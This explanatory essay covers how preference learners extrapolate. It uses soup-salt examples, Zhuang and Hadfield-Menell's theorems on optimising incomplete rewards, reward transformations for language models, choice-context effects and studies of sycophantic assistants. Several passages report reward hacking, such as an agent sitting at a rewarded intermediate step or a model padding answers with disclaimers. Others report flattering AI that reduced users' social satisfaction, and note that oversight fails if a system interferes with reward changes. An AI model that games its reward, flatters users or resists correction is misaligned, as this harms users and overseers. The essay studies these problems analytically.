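For example, suppose that liking for soup equals the logarithm of its salt content, so more salt is always better. Tasters rate soups spread evenly from almost no salt to 1 per cent. Apart from a constant, the best-fitting quadratic is 8x − 5x², where x is the percentage of salt. It peaks at 0.8 per cent and falls by 0.20 between there and 1 per cent, while real liking rises by 0.22. Adding more tasters would make b more significant but would not move the false peak.

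The trouble starts at the low end of the scale, where liking climbs very steeply with added salt. A quadratic that bends enough to fit this climb has to keep bending at higher salt levels. Simonsohn (2025), in *Bending Over Backwards*, found the same problem in a published claim that workers are most creative when they use AI a moderate amount. In the data, 188 workers rated their own AI use from 1 to 7, and their supervisors rated their creativity. About 38 per cent of the workers rated their use between 1 and 2, and fewer than 10 per cent rated it 6 or above. When Simonsohn removed the lightest users, the inverted U disappeared, even though all the heavy users were still in the data.

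Simonsohn instead fits two separate straight lines, one to the low values of x and one to the high values. There is evidence of an inverted U only if the first line slopes up, the second slopes down, and each slope is significant on its own. The lines don't have to meet or match the true curve, because each only estimates the average slope over its part of the range. A procedure that Simonsohn calls "Robin Hood" chooses the dividing point to strengthen the weaker line. On the creativity data, the test gave a p-value of 0.81, which is no evidence of a decline.

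*With or Without U* had already argued that the usual test is flawed and proposed another. In the blog post *Two-lines*, Simonsohn (2017) objects that earlier corrections of this kind still assume that the true curve is quadratic. He adds that a quadratic can miss a real U shape as well as find a false one.

### Do the chatbot studies show a decline?

The tomato soup study meets the two-lines standard in substance, because its direct comparisons show that people liked 0.25 per cent salt better than 0.04 per cent, and 0.5 per cent better than 1 per cent. The two chatbot studies have less evidence for the later fall than for the initial rise.

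Yu and Rau did not rely on a quadratic, so they avoid that mistake. For trust and competence, they report highly significant overall tests of whether the five levels differ. But such a test could give the same result if trust rose steadily from the first level to the last. The evidence that trust falls is the pattern of the averages, and they report no separate test of the drop. A separate test is even more necessary for the second rise in warmth, because that rise depends on one level in one of the four types of conflict.

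Kirk and colleagues base their peak on a curve with linear, quadratic and cubic terms. A false peak is less likely here than in the creativity study because the researchers assigned the doses and about 400 people received each one, so the data are not crowded at one end. The cubic term also lets the curve level off without turning down as sharply as a quadratic would. Still, the three terms, though significant, describe the whole curve, and the main paper reports no separate test of the drop from 0.5 to 1.

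With five doses, the falling half of a two-lines test would amount to comparing those two groups. Kirk and colleagues' results for engagement suggest how sensitive that comparison would be. They report a 7.4-point difference, with a 95 per cent interval of about 2 points either way, between groups twice as large. With 400 people in each group, the interval would widen to about 3 points either way, so the strongest version would have to score roughly 3 points below the moderate one for the decline to be significant on its own.

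## What if more of one quality costs another?

Ratings can rise and then fall even when nobody has had enough of anything. Suppose a diner likes both vegetables and broth and would always welcome more of either. The bowl holds ten spoonfuls, so each extra spoonful of vegetables displaces one of broth. With a spoonfuls of vegetables and b of broth, the diner values a full bowl at

value = √(a × b), where a + b = 10

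| Vegetables (a) | Broth (b) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 8 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 7 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.9 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

If the diner ranks only the first four bowls, the bowl with more vegetables always ranks higher. A program that keeps adding vegetables will improve the soup once more, at five spoonfuls, and then make it worse, until at nine spoonfuls it is no better than it was at one.

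All else equal, the diner's preference for vegetables is monotone, so if the broth stays at six spoonfuls, more vegetables are always better. Among full bowls, the only ones the program can make, the preference peaks at five spoonfuls of vegetables. Extra vegetables add value at a rate of ½√(b/a), and the lost broth takes it away at a rate of ½√(a/b). At four spoonfuls of vegetables these rates are 0.61 and 0.41, so the swap is worth making. At five they are equal. Past five, more vegetables still add value, but less than the lost broth takes away, and at nine the rates are 0.17 and 1.5.

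The peak therefore depends on the size of the bowl. The diner would want ten spoonfuls of vegetables in a bowl that holds 20, whereas a cook who likes 0.7 per cent salt wants that concentration in any pot. Like the diner, the shoppers in Afriat's theorem can want more of everything and still leave some goods unbought.

The ranking of the four bowls would also fit a diner who dislikes broth, because the bowls with more vegetables always had less broth. The program could check by offering a bowl that isn't full. If the diner prefers four spoonfuls of vegetables with six of broth to four of each, the diner likes broth. But the program can locate the peak only if the diner compares bowls in which one ingredient has replaced the other, including some with more vegetables than broth.

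### When the reward leaves something out

The program went wrong because its score counted vegetables but ignored broth. Such omissions are hard to avoid. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions to contracts, which routinely leave things out because a complete one would be impossible or too costly to write.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out what happens when a system optimises an incomplete reward. They assume that:

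- People value several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better.
- The attributes compete for limited resources. Formally, a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C rises with every attribute.
- Each attribute has a minimum.
- The reward counts only some of the attributes and always rises with each of those.
- The system keeps going until the reward is as high as it can be.

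Their first theorem is that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. Lowering it a little would free resources that the system could use to raise an attribute the reward counts. That would increase the reward, so the system can't have settled. This happens even though the reward doesn't penalize the omitted attribute.

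Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this need not be a disaster. If the kitchen always puts at least four spoonfuls of broth in the bowl, the program will stop at six spoonfuls of vegetables, and the soup will be worth 4.9, as much as the best ranked example.

Their second theorem gives the condition for unlimited harm. Roughly, for any chosen level of utility, a large enough change to the world in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or below that level. Optimising any incomplete reward will then eventually push utility below that level, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition tends to hold when each attribute has diminishing returns, so that the system sacrifices more and more of what it ignores for gains that matter less and less. The condition fails if the diner values a bowl at a + b, because every full bowl is then worth ten and replacing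 all the broth with vegetables does no harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the problem using a system that recommends content. Its designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and screen space. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement quality.

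Suppose the two rewarded attributes, revenue and engagement quality, start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16, and none can fall below zero. As the system raises the rewarded pair together, the total climbs to 20, with all four at 5, and then falls to 14.1, with the rewarded pair at 7.07 and the others at zero. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own version, people also ended up worse off than at the start, whichever two attributes the reward included.

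The damage in this example depends heavily on the assumption that the system never stops early. When the rewarded attributes reach 7, the reward is at 99 per cent of its maximum and the total is still 16. All the damage relative to the starting point happens in the last 1 per cent. The damage depends just as much on the assumption that everything competes for the same resources. If higher engagement quality also improved community well-being, the system would have less reason to sacrifice well-being, even though the reward didn't include it.

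A reward can also fail by including something that people want only as a means. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can reach a very valuable goal but must then spend a long time in an ordinary state. If the learned reward gives even slight credit for a step toward the goal, the agent can collect more reward on average by staying at that step forever.

### Holding things still, or checking often

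One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to make the system leave the omitted attributes unchanged. Any rise in the reward is then a real improvement, as long as the reward correctly values the attributes it does count. But this can rule out worthwhile swaps. If the bowl holds four spoonfuls of vegetables and six of broth, and the program isn't allowed to change the amount of broth, it can't reach the better bowl with five of each. It is also hard to make a system avoid affecting a large set of things that nobody has listed.

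The other remedy is for a person to check on the system at regular intervals and either change the reward or switch the system off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the system could destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute to gain a tiny amount of a rewarded one, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the system is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only when it needs the resources for a rewarded one.

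The person can then choose what to reward by each attribute's sensitivity, the utility it adds per unit of resource. If the reward always counts the attributes with the highest sensitivity, small steps are sure to help. The person would reward vegetables when the bowl holds four spoonfuls of them, and broth when it holds nine. The person has to change the reward before the system goes too far, and the system must not interfere with those changes. When there are many attributes, improvement can stall before the best state. Combining the two remedies prevents this, because if the reward covers only the most and least sensitive attributes at each step and the system leaves the rest alone, the process converges to the best possible state.

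Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that both remedies are hard to put into practice. The person also has to know the sensitivity of every attribute, including the ones left out. If the designers omitted well-being because they couldn't measure it, they will struggle to tell when it has become the most urgent thing to reward. The model leaves out people's uncertainty about their own preferences and disagreements between people.

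### Can a weighted sum strike the balance?

Even if designers list every quality, they still have to combine them into one score. The usual way is a weighted sum, such as 0.6a + 0.4b. This can fit the diner's ranking of the first four bowls perfectly, but no choice of weights leads to the best bowl. Each spoonful of vegetables adds 0.6 and replaces broth worth 0.4, however many vegetables are already there, so the program fills the bowl with vegetables. If broth has the larger weight, the program serves plain broth. If the weights are equal, all full bowls score the same.

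People also do not always give each additional unit of a quality the same weight. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Ten of them used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Three considered only whether a patient had dependants, not how many, and one explained that the suffering would be enormous whether one child or two lost a parent. Four counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, having learned that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. For some, the importance of one feature also depended on another. For example, dependants mattered only if they were young.

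A program that fitted a weight to choices between patients with no dependants and patients with one would wrongly predict that these people give a patient with five dependants five times the credit they give a patient with one. But many participants said weighing up features was the closest match to how they decided, though they could say only which features weighed more, not by how much. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common each approach is.

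Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, assume that more is better with all else equal, in the sense that a higher score on any criterion never lowers the overall score. They prove that for some preferences of this kind, even the best weighted sum is as bad as random guessing, up to a constant factor. The same is true of more flexible models that rescale each criterion and allow for interactions.

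The constant factor makes this result much weaker than it sounds. On a scale where the largest possible squared error is 1, the proof guarantees a squared error of only about 1/18,000, or a typical miss of 0.7 per cent of the scale. The theorem shows that some error can remain however much data a learner has, but it doesn't show that the error is large. Kitch and Shah's simulations are more worrying. When a simulated evaluator judged each item by its weakest criterion, a linear model's error after 1,000 examples was more than 13 times that of the method they propose.

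Weights can also misrepresent what people care about. Suppose an evaluator gives a paper 1 if it is both sound and novel, and 0 otherwise, so the two qualities matter equally. The data contain 10 papers with both qualities, 10 that are only sound and 30 that are only novel. Fitting a weighted sum by least squares gives soundness a weight of 0.43 and novelty 0.14. Soundness appears three times as important as novelty only because fewer papers are sound but not novel than novel but not sound.

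### Hotels and research papers

Kitch and Shah's method fits a function that never falls as any criterion rises, with an adjustable penalty for departing from a weighted sum. It sets the strength of the penalty by testing predictions on held-out data. Unless a pure weighted sum predicts best, the method's predictions level off beyond the examples, so an item that beats every example on every criterion gets only the highest score fitted to those examples.

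The method was tested on four sets of Tripadvisor reviews, each with about 200,000 to 370,000 ratings. Travellers had given hotels one to five stars overall and for six criteria, such as service and location. Compared with a weighted sum, the method reduced the error in predicting overall ratings by 8 to 12 per cent. Most of the weighted sum's error came from variation that no function of the six criteria could explain. The method reduced the rest by 54 to 69 per cent.

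The fitted function showed diminishing returns. For a hotel with three stars on everything else, raising service from one star to two made a large difference, but raising it from four to five made almost none. If a hotel spent its whole budget on service because better service had always raised its ratings, it would eventually waste money that could have improved the rooms.

Kitch and Shah found a different pattern in 75,859 peer reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 4 on contribution, soundness and presentation, and gave an overall rating from 0 to 10. An extra point on one criterion added about 0.4 points to the overall rating if the other two scores were 1 or 2, but about 1.2 if they were 3 or 4. The weighted sum predicted new reviews less accurately than every more flexible version they tried. But in reviews from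 2023 to 2025, their method's advantage over a weighted sum was not statistically significant.

The diner's formula has the same property, since an extra spoonful of vegetables is worth more in a bowl with plenty of broth. A learner that measured the value of good presentation only on weak papers would be right to assume that more is better, but would underestimate how much better for strong papers. Neither dataset shows what must be given up to make an improvement, though. An author deciding whether to spend another week on presentation would also need to know how much that week could improve the paper's soundness.

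### Giving high scores less credit

Language model developers face the same problem when they train on several reward models. If they add up scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, a very helpful but dangerous answer can score the same as one that is acceptable on both. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, reshape the scores before adding them. They took the idea from the Inada conditions, which economists use to describe a good such as bread. The first piece is enormously valuable to someone who has none, and each extra piece adds less utility than the one before, eventually almost nothing but always something.

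Their transformation replaces a score r with

U(r − τ + 1) if r is above τ

β × (r − τ) if r is at or below τ

where U(x) = (x^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), or the natural logarithm of x when γ is 1. The three parameters do different jobs:

- τ is the threshold at which a score becomes acceptable.
- β is the penalty for each point below the threshold.
- γ is the curvature, which controls how quickly extra points above the threshold lose their value.

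The researchers chose τ = 0, β = 2 and γ = 1, and transformed only the harmlessness score. Suppose one answer scores 5 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness, and another scores 1 for each. Both add up to 2. The transformation changes the first answer's harmlessness score to −6 and the second's to ln 2, so the totals become −1 and about 1.7.

The comparisons alone can't determine the threshold, because they show only differences between scores. Maura-Rivero and colleagues chose the parameters by trying several combinations and keeping the one whose answers won most often.

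They trained a small model, Gemma 2B, with and without the transformation, and a larger model compared the answers. The 75 per cent win rate they report for harmlessness leaves out ties, which made up more than half of the comparisons. With ties included, the results against the plain sum were:

| Version | Harmlessness: won, lost, tied | Helpfulness: won, lost, tied |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen version (β = 2, γ = 1) | 34%, 11%, 55% | 42%, 39%, 19% |
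| Without the extra penalty (β = 1, γ = 1) | 16%, 2%, 82% | 4%, 51%, 45% |
| Without the curvature (β = 2, γ = 0) | 31%, 17%, 52% | 50%, 34%, 16% |

The chosen version was clearly less harmful than the plain sum and about as helpful. But the plain sum was a weak baseline, because its model had learned to pad answers with disclaimers, smiley faces and "I hope this helps!"

Shrinking returns explain less of the improvement than the penalty does. The penalty alone beat the plain sum on both measures, and adding shrinking returns to it improved harmlessness but reduced helpfulness. With shrinking returns alone, the model became far less helpful because it kept avoiding the question. This is odd, since giving less credit for extra harmlessness should leave a model freer to be helpful. Something besides the shape of the function, such as variation between training runs, may have affected the results.

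### Do shrinking returns solve the problem or postpone it?

Logarithms can solve this problem completely for the diner. If the program scores a bowl as ln a + ln b, it ranks all bowls exactly as the diner does, because this sum is twice the logarithm of √(a × b). The researchers' version, ln(a + 1) + ln(b + 1), also leads to five spoonfuls of each.

Both scores need the transformation, however. If the program transforms only the vegetables and scores a bowl as ln(a + 1) + b, it does best with no vegetables at all, and the soup is worth nothing to the diner. This happens because every spoonful of broth adds the same amount to the score, while each extra spoonful of vegetables adds less. In the language model experiment, each point of helpfulness counted in full. The penalty discourages the model from letting harmlessness fall below the threshold, but it subtracts only two points for each point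 below. An answer that scores −10 for harmlessness loses 20 points, which an extra 20 points of helpfulness would offset.

Transforming helpfulness as well would make the same loss much harder to offset. With a logarithm, an answer would need a helpfulness score of about 485 million. The logarithm has no upper limit, so a high enough score could still offset the loss in principle, but reward models are unlikely to produce one. Greater curvature can impose a limit. With γ at 2, U can never exceed 1, so no amount of helpfulness can compensate for a harmlessness score below −0.5.

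None of this protects a quality that the designers left out of the reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem applies to any reward that always rises with the attributes it counts, as a logarithm does. A system that maximises the logarithm of vegetables will remove just as much broth as one that maximises vegetables, because both scores are highest when the bowl contains only vegetables.

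Diminishing returns can stop a system from raising a score indefinitely if there is also a penalty, such as the KL penalty in language model training. Suppose each extra point of a score r adds a penalty of 0.1. A system that gets a full point of credit for each extra point will never stop, but one whose total credit is ln(r + 1) will stop at r = 9, because beyond that the added credit is smaller than the added penalty. That may already be too far, because the stopping point depends on the size of the penalty and not on how much of the omitted quality remains. Without a penalty, a logarithm always rewards a higher score, while a target range stops rewarding increases once the score is within it.

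## Does the situation change what counts as better?

A target range for salt works only while the right range stays the same. A cook who likes 0.7 per cent salt when working at a desk may want 0.9 per cent after a long run, and a program that has learned only one of these figures will be wrong in the other situation.

Judgments can depend on context for different reasons. Other soups on the table can make a soup seem better or worse. Tasting two soups together can lead to a different verdict than tasting each alone. The cook may also want something else that day, or a different cook may be judging. Other options and comparison influence every ranking, because a ranking requires at least two soups.

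### The pull of the middle

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, asked 372 students to choose among three calculators. The ones with more functions were also more likely to need repair within two years. Different students saw different sets of three, taken from a line of five models. Simonson and Tversky, in *Choice in Context*, give the full results:

| Calculator | First set | Second set | Third set |
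|---|---|---|---|
| 8 functions, 1% need repair | 5% | | |
| 16 functions, 3% | 48% | 26% | |
| 24 functions, 5% | 47% | 45% | 36% |
| 32 functions, 7% | | 29% | 40% |
| 40 functions, 9% | | | 24% |

The middle calculator was the most popular in every set, though only narrowly in the first. This is the compromise effect, in which an option becomes more popular when it lies between two others. The share of students who chose the 16-function model was 26 per cent when it was an extreme option and 48 per cent when it was the middle one.

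If people picked the option nearest their ideal point, a new extreme option would take customers mainly from its neighbour. Simonson and Tversky tested this with cameras from a shop catalogue. People choosing between a $169.99 camera and a $239.99 one split evenly. When other people could also choose a $469.99 camera, 22 per cent chose the cheapest, 57 per cent the middle one and 21 per cent the most expensive. The cheapest camera's share fell by more than half, even though the $239.99 camera was closer to the new one.

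This can mislead a program that searches for the cook's ideal level of salt. If the program offers three soups at a time and takes the winner as the ideal, it may find a different ideal for every set. Just adding a saltier soup that hardly anyone chooses could also make the ideal seem higher.

Offering soups in pairs removes the middle option, but only if people don't have a third soup in mind. Simonson asked students to choose between a calculator battery that lasts 12 hours and one that lasts 14 hours but is more likely to corrode. 43 per cent chose the 14-hour battery. Among students who also saw a 16-hour battery that was out of stock, 60 per cent chose the 14-hour battery.

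Simonson and Tversky's explanation is that people give a disadvantage more weight than an equal advantage. Imagine three products that score 1, 2 and 3 for quality and 3, 2 and 1 for cheapness, and a shopper who counts each point of disadvantage double. Two neighbouring products tie, because each has one point of advantage and one of disadvantage over the other. With all three on offer, the shopper's totals are

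middle product: (1 − 2) + (1 − 2) = −2

either end product: (1 − 2) + (2 − 4) = −3

The middle product does best because it is never far behind on anything.

Adding a middle option can draw people away from one extreme much more than the other. People were almost equally likely to choose a $39.99 cassette player and a $149.99 one when those were the only two. After Simonson and Tversky added a $64.99 model, 9 per cent chose the cheapest and 43 per cent the most expensive. People avoided the lowest quality more than the highest price. A learner that saw only the choices among three players would have inferred a much stronger preference for quality than one that saw only the choices between two.

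### Does a bad option help a similar one?

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, reported a different effect of a third option, called the attraction effect. They added a decoy that was clearly worse than one of the two original options but not clearly worse than the other. In one of their tests, 44 per cent of people chose a particular car without a decoy, and 66 per cent chose it when the options included a decoy clearly worse than it.

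Simonson's beer experiment shows how a decoy can change which option people choose. Without a decoy, 31 per cent of students chose a $1.90 six-pack with a quality rating of 65 over a $2.80 one with a rating of 75. Adding a $2.20 six-pack, also rated 65, raised the cheaper beer's share to 43 per cent, because it was now obviously a better buy than the added one. Adding a $3.10 six-pack rated 75 instead made the $2.80 beer the obvious better buy, and the cheaper beer's share fell to 19 per cent.

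These results violate regularity, the rule that adding an option can't make an existing one more likely to be chosen. Anyone who has a fixed ranking and picks the best item available obeys this rule. Most models of choice satisfy it too, including the usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options. Tang and Feng (2025) use that extension in *Beyond Pairwise* to train language models on choices among several answers. They assume that each answer has its own reward and that the other answers affect the choice only through their own rewards. An answer therefore can't become more likely to be chosen by being in the middle or by resembling a worse one.

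The attraction effect may be confined to fairly artificial choices. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 38 studies and found the effect in four of the five that described the options purely in numbers. It never appeared in the 27 studies where people could see, touch, taste or otherwise judge at least one quality without a number. For example, adding a worse gamble doubled the share of people choosing a similar one, from 14 to 28 per cent, when the odds were written as percentages, but the share only rose from 24 to 26 per cent when a shaded wheel showed the same odds. In a tasting of soft drinks, adding watered-down grape reduced the share choosing full-strength grape from 53 to 39 per cent, although that drop narrowly missed statistical significance.

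The effect's discoverers replied that it depends on people noticing that one option beats another and not already having a strong favourite. In *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice*, Liu and Trueblood describe a long-held idea that fits this reply. Under this idea, such effects arise when people construct their preferences on the spot, and should vanish once preferences are stable. Decoys may even help people form preferences. According to *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences*, people who had chosen computers that beat a decoy were later less drawn to compromise options than people who had chosen equivalent computers from pairs.

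Frederick and colleagues did not test the compromise effect, and the cameras that showed it came with pictures and ordinary catalogue descriptions. But they failed to reproduce two attraction results from the same paper as the camera study. Reading a language model's answer is probably more like tasting a drink than comparing two numbers, so a bad third answer may do little to help the answer it resembles. An extreme third answer seems the greater risk. If annotators rank a curt answer, a friendly one and a gushing one, the friendly answer may win partly because it falls between the other two.

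### Side by side or one at a time

People rank soups next to each other but usually eat only one. The psychologist Christopher Hsee showed in 1996 that judging options side by side (joint evaluation) can produce the opposite order from judging each one alone (separate evaluation). People who saw two second-hand music dictionaries together offered more for the one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover than for an intact one with 10,000 entries. When each person saw only one dictionary, people offered more for the intact one. A torn cover looks bad by itself, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see a dictionary with 20,000.

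In 2004 Hsee and Jiao Zhang described a related mistake, distinction bias. People who compare options side by side overestimate how much the difference will matter once they have only one of them.

Distinction bias is a particular problem for a learner that extrapolates, because the learner can treat a difference that is easy to notice as one that is worth a lot. Suppose a cook alternates spoonfuls of two soups, with 0.60 and 0.65 per cent salt, and picks the saltier one nine times out of ten. The cook would enjoy either soup equally if it were served alone at lunch. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the nine-in-ten choices into a gap of 2.2 points. A straight-line score that fits this gap adds 44 points for each additional 1 per cent of salt, so a soup with 1.2 per cent scores 24 points more than the one with 0.65.

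Comparing answers side by side is sometimes a better guide than evaluating them separately. Someone who reads a single medical answer may not realise that it leaves out an important warning, but a second answer that includes the warning makes the omission obvious. Simonson and Tversky expected other options to have less effect when people judge each option by its own qualities, but they did not test this.

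Experiments with flattering AI systems have used both ways of judging. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), each participant dealt with only one assistant. People who discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic assistant rated its answers about 9 per cent higher in quality than other people rated those of a less flattering one. They also became less willing to repair the conflict. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to three assistants and chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic one.

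So people can favour flattery without comparing it with anything, and distinction bias can't be the whole explanation. That bias might still exaggerate the preference. Neither experiment had people judge the same answers both alone and side by side, and a 9 per cent higher rating can't easily be compared with a 54.6 per cent share of choices.

The choice among three assistants is also relevant to the compromise effect. One assistant agreed with the user, one challenged the user, and the middle option stayed neutral. Most people chose one of the other two over the neutral assistant. Some people may still have chosen it because it was in the middle, but we can't tell without a group that chose between only two assistants.

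### When do people want agreement?

People's preference for agreement also depends on what they have said. Someone who makes a correct claim has good reason to want an assistant to confirm it. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify users' claims and grade how far each answer agreed with them in three collections of human preferences. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer as if they had made the request themselves. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public voted between answers to their own questions. Community Alignment gathered choices from annotators in five countries to study differences in values.

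The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement was weak. When one answer in a pair was more agreeable, people preferred it only about 59 per cent of the time in the first two collections and 52 per cent in the third. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference is concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. This fits HH-RLHF and Community Alignment fairly well, but in Chatbot Arena people favoured agreement by a larger margin for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones.

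As the user's claim became more consequential, the margin rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the annotators' roles matter. People voting on answers to their own questions may want support, while people asked to think about values may be more willing to reward a correction. The collections also contain different questions and answers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the role. Even so, whether a reward model learns to reward agreement with a mistaken moral claim could depend on which collection it was trained on.

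### People who ask for shorter answers

People's preferences for length can vary a lot. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed the 2023 ratings that Kirk and colleagues later used to tune the models in PRISM-X. The 1,396 raters scored 29,347 answers from 1 to 100, with up to four answers per prompt. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others for the same prompt scored 5.6 points higher on average, after accounting for other features and for which model wrote it. This difference was larger when the prompt was long or the topic was controversial.

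Length counted for less with people who had asked for shorter answers in written feedback on other conversations. This held even when Chen and colleagues used only feedback from earlier conversations, so these requests can help predict later ratings. General priorities, such as caring more about facts than creativity, did not predict how much weight a person gave to length.

The fitted relationship implies that length would add nothing to the ratings of someone who asked for shorter answers in half of their conversations. But such a person would be about eight standard deviations from the average, so this is an extrapolation. A separate estimate of how widely the weights vary is a better guide to how many people prefer shorter answers. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9 per cent of people would tend to rate shorter answers higher, other things being equal.

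Finding those people is difficult. Because most people had only about six conversations, the weight a person gave to length in half of them barely predicted the weight they gave it in the other half. Adding the requests to a model that ignored individual differences improved its predictions of which answer a person would rate higher by 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of people in general. The answers were also short, with a median of 57 words, so the results don't show whether people who liked 80 words better than 40 would like 800 better still.

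### After three weeks of agreement

A preference can also depend on how much time people have had to see the consequences. The 500 people who chose among three assistants had exchanged only a few messages with each. Those who chose the sycophantic one tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

In the same paper, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned another 1,364 people a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or none. Those with an assistant discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. The sycophantic assistant kept its appeal, unlike the relationship-seeking models that people tired of over a month. Its users consistently found it more helpful than users of the neutral assistant found theirs, and felt increasingly understood by it.

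However, they reported less satisfaction with their real-life social contact, 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They spent about as much time with other people as users of the neutral assistant did. The researchers attributed part of the difference to how close the assistant came to making users feel as understood as the people in their lives did. The effect is small, and social satisfaction was not one of the study's main measures.

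The quick choice was therefore a reasonable guide to how the conversations would feel, but not to their effect on the rest of people's lives. The results don't show whether three weeks of use would change anyone's choice, because one group chose an assistant and a different group used one for three weeks.

### Can a fuller description rescue the assumption?

A defender of the more-is-better assumption could say that all these learners were missing information. On this view, if a learner recorded the other options, the method of judging, the task and the person, it would find a stable preference, and more of the right feature would always be better.

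Accounting for the situation can make a preference stable, but it doesn't show that more is always better. If the program knows when the cook has been running, it can learn that the cook wants 0.9 per cent salt after a run and 0.7 per cent at other times. In both situations, the cook likes the food less if it has more salt than that.

Some fuller descriptions do solve the problem. Huber and colleagues discuss a diner who never orders the most expensive dish. Adding a more expensive dish to the menu can make the diner order the one that used to cost the most, which looks inconsistent if a program scores each dish separately. A program that also records which dish costs the most can predict the diner's choice from a new menu. It can identify that dish before the diner orders, and its prediction could be wrong.

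Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, propose a similar fix for agreeable answers. They distinguish deference (giving in to the user's opinion) from receptiveness (showing an understanding of it). Common measures of sycophancy mix the two. When the researchers had a language model rewrite people's replies to be more receptive, the replies scored as more sycophantic, even though 98 per cent still told the user that they were in the wrong.

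The researchers then showed 200 people pairs of replies that reached the same verdict. People rated the more receptive version of a human reply 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale. The same overall pattern held among those who thought the user was in the wrong, so receptiveness seems to predict preference more consistently than agreement does. But making a reply more receptive doesn't always raise its rating much. Rewriting replies that language models had written increased their receptiveness almost as much but raised their ratings by only 0.13 points, perhaps because they were already fairly receptive.

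Other descriptions restate the problem without solving it. "The right amount of salt for this cook today" is a feature of which more is always better, but the program has to know the right amount before it can measure the feature. Adding more circumstances can also leave the problem unsolved. If each tasting is described in so much detail that no two match, no choice can contradict another, and the preference looks stable only because no choice could show that it isn't.

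"Appropriate agreement" would be an empty label of this kind if it just meant the agreement that people prefer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid this by judging whether a claim is valid without looking at which answer won. Their grader matched the majority of human judges on 92 per cent of test items. But knowing whether a claim is valid is not enough to predict preferences, because people did not consistently favour agreement with valid claims and disfavour it with invalid ones when judging the moral claims in Chatbot Arena. A learner would also need to know who was judging and why.

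Each extra circumstance gives the program more to learn. Detecting that cook B's liking for salt was fading took about 285 judgments of each pair of soups. Ten yes-or-no circumstances, such as whether the cook has been running, make 1,024 situations, and learning each one separately would take about 290,000 judgments of each pair. The program can learn from far fewer if it assumes that each circumstance shifts the cook's ideal by a fixed amount, whatever the others are. It can then predict what a tired, hungry cook wants after a run without any rankings from a cook in that state, but it is extrapolating again, from one situation to another.

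## How can a learner find where more stops being better?

Suppose the soup program has the right feature, cook and situation, but can't determine whether more than 0.6 per cent salt would make the soup better or worse. It can have the cook taste saltier soups, fit a model in which liking can peak, stay close to the soups already tasted, or be given a target salt level. Each remedy needs information that the first three tastings didn't provide, and each has a drawback.

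### Tasting past the peak

Four curves fit the cook's fading preference for salt, and choices among the first three soups can't distinguish them. If a program gives each curve a 25 per cent chance, a thousand more tastings of those soups won't change those chances.

Comparing level 3 with level 7 (1.4 per cent salt) is far more informative. The table shows what happens if the cook picks level 3.

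| Above level 3, the utility | Chance of picking level 3 | Probability after one such pick | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| peaks at 3.5 and then falls (cook B) | 95% | 49% | 83% |
| rises slightly to 3.5 and then stays flat | 48% | 25% | 11% |
| keeps rising, each step worth half the last | 38% | 20% | 6% |
| keeps rising by 0.5 a level | 12% | 6% | under 1% |

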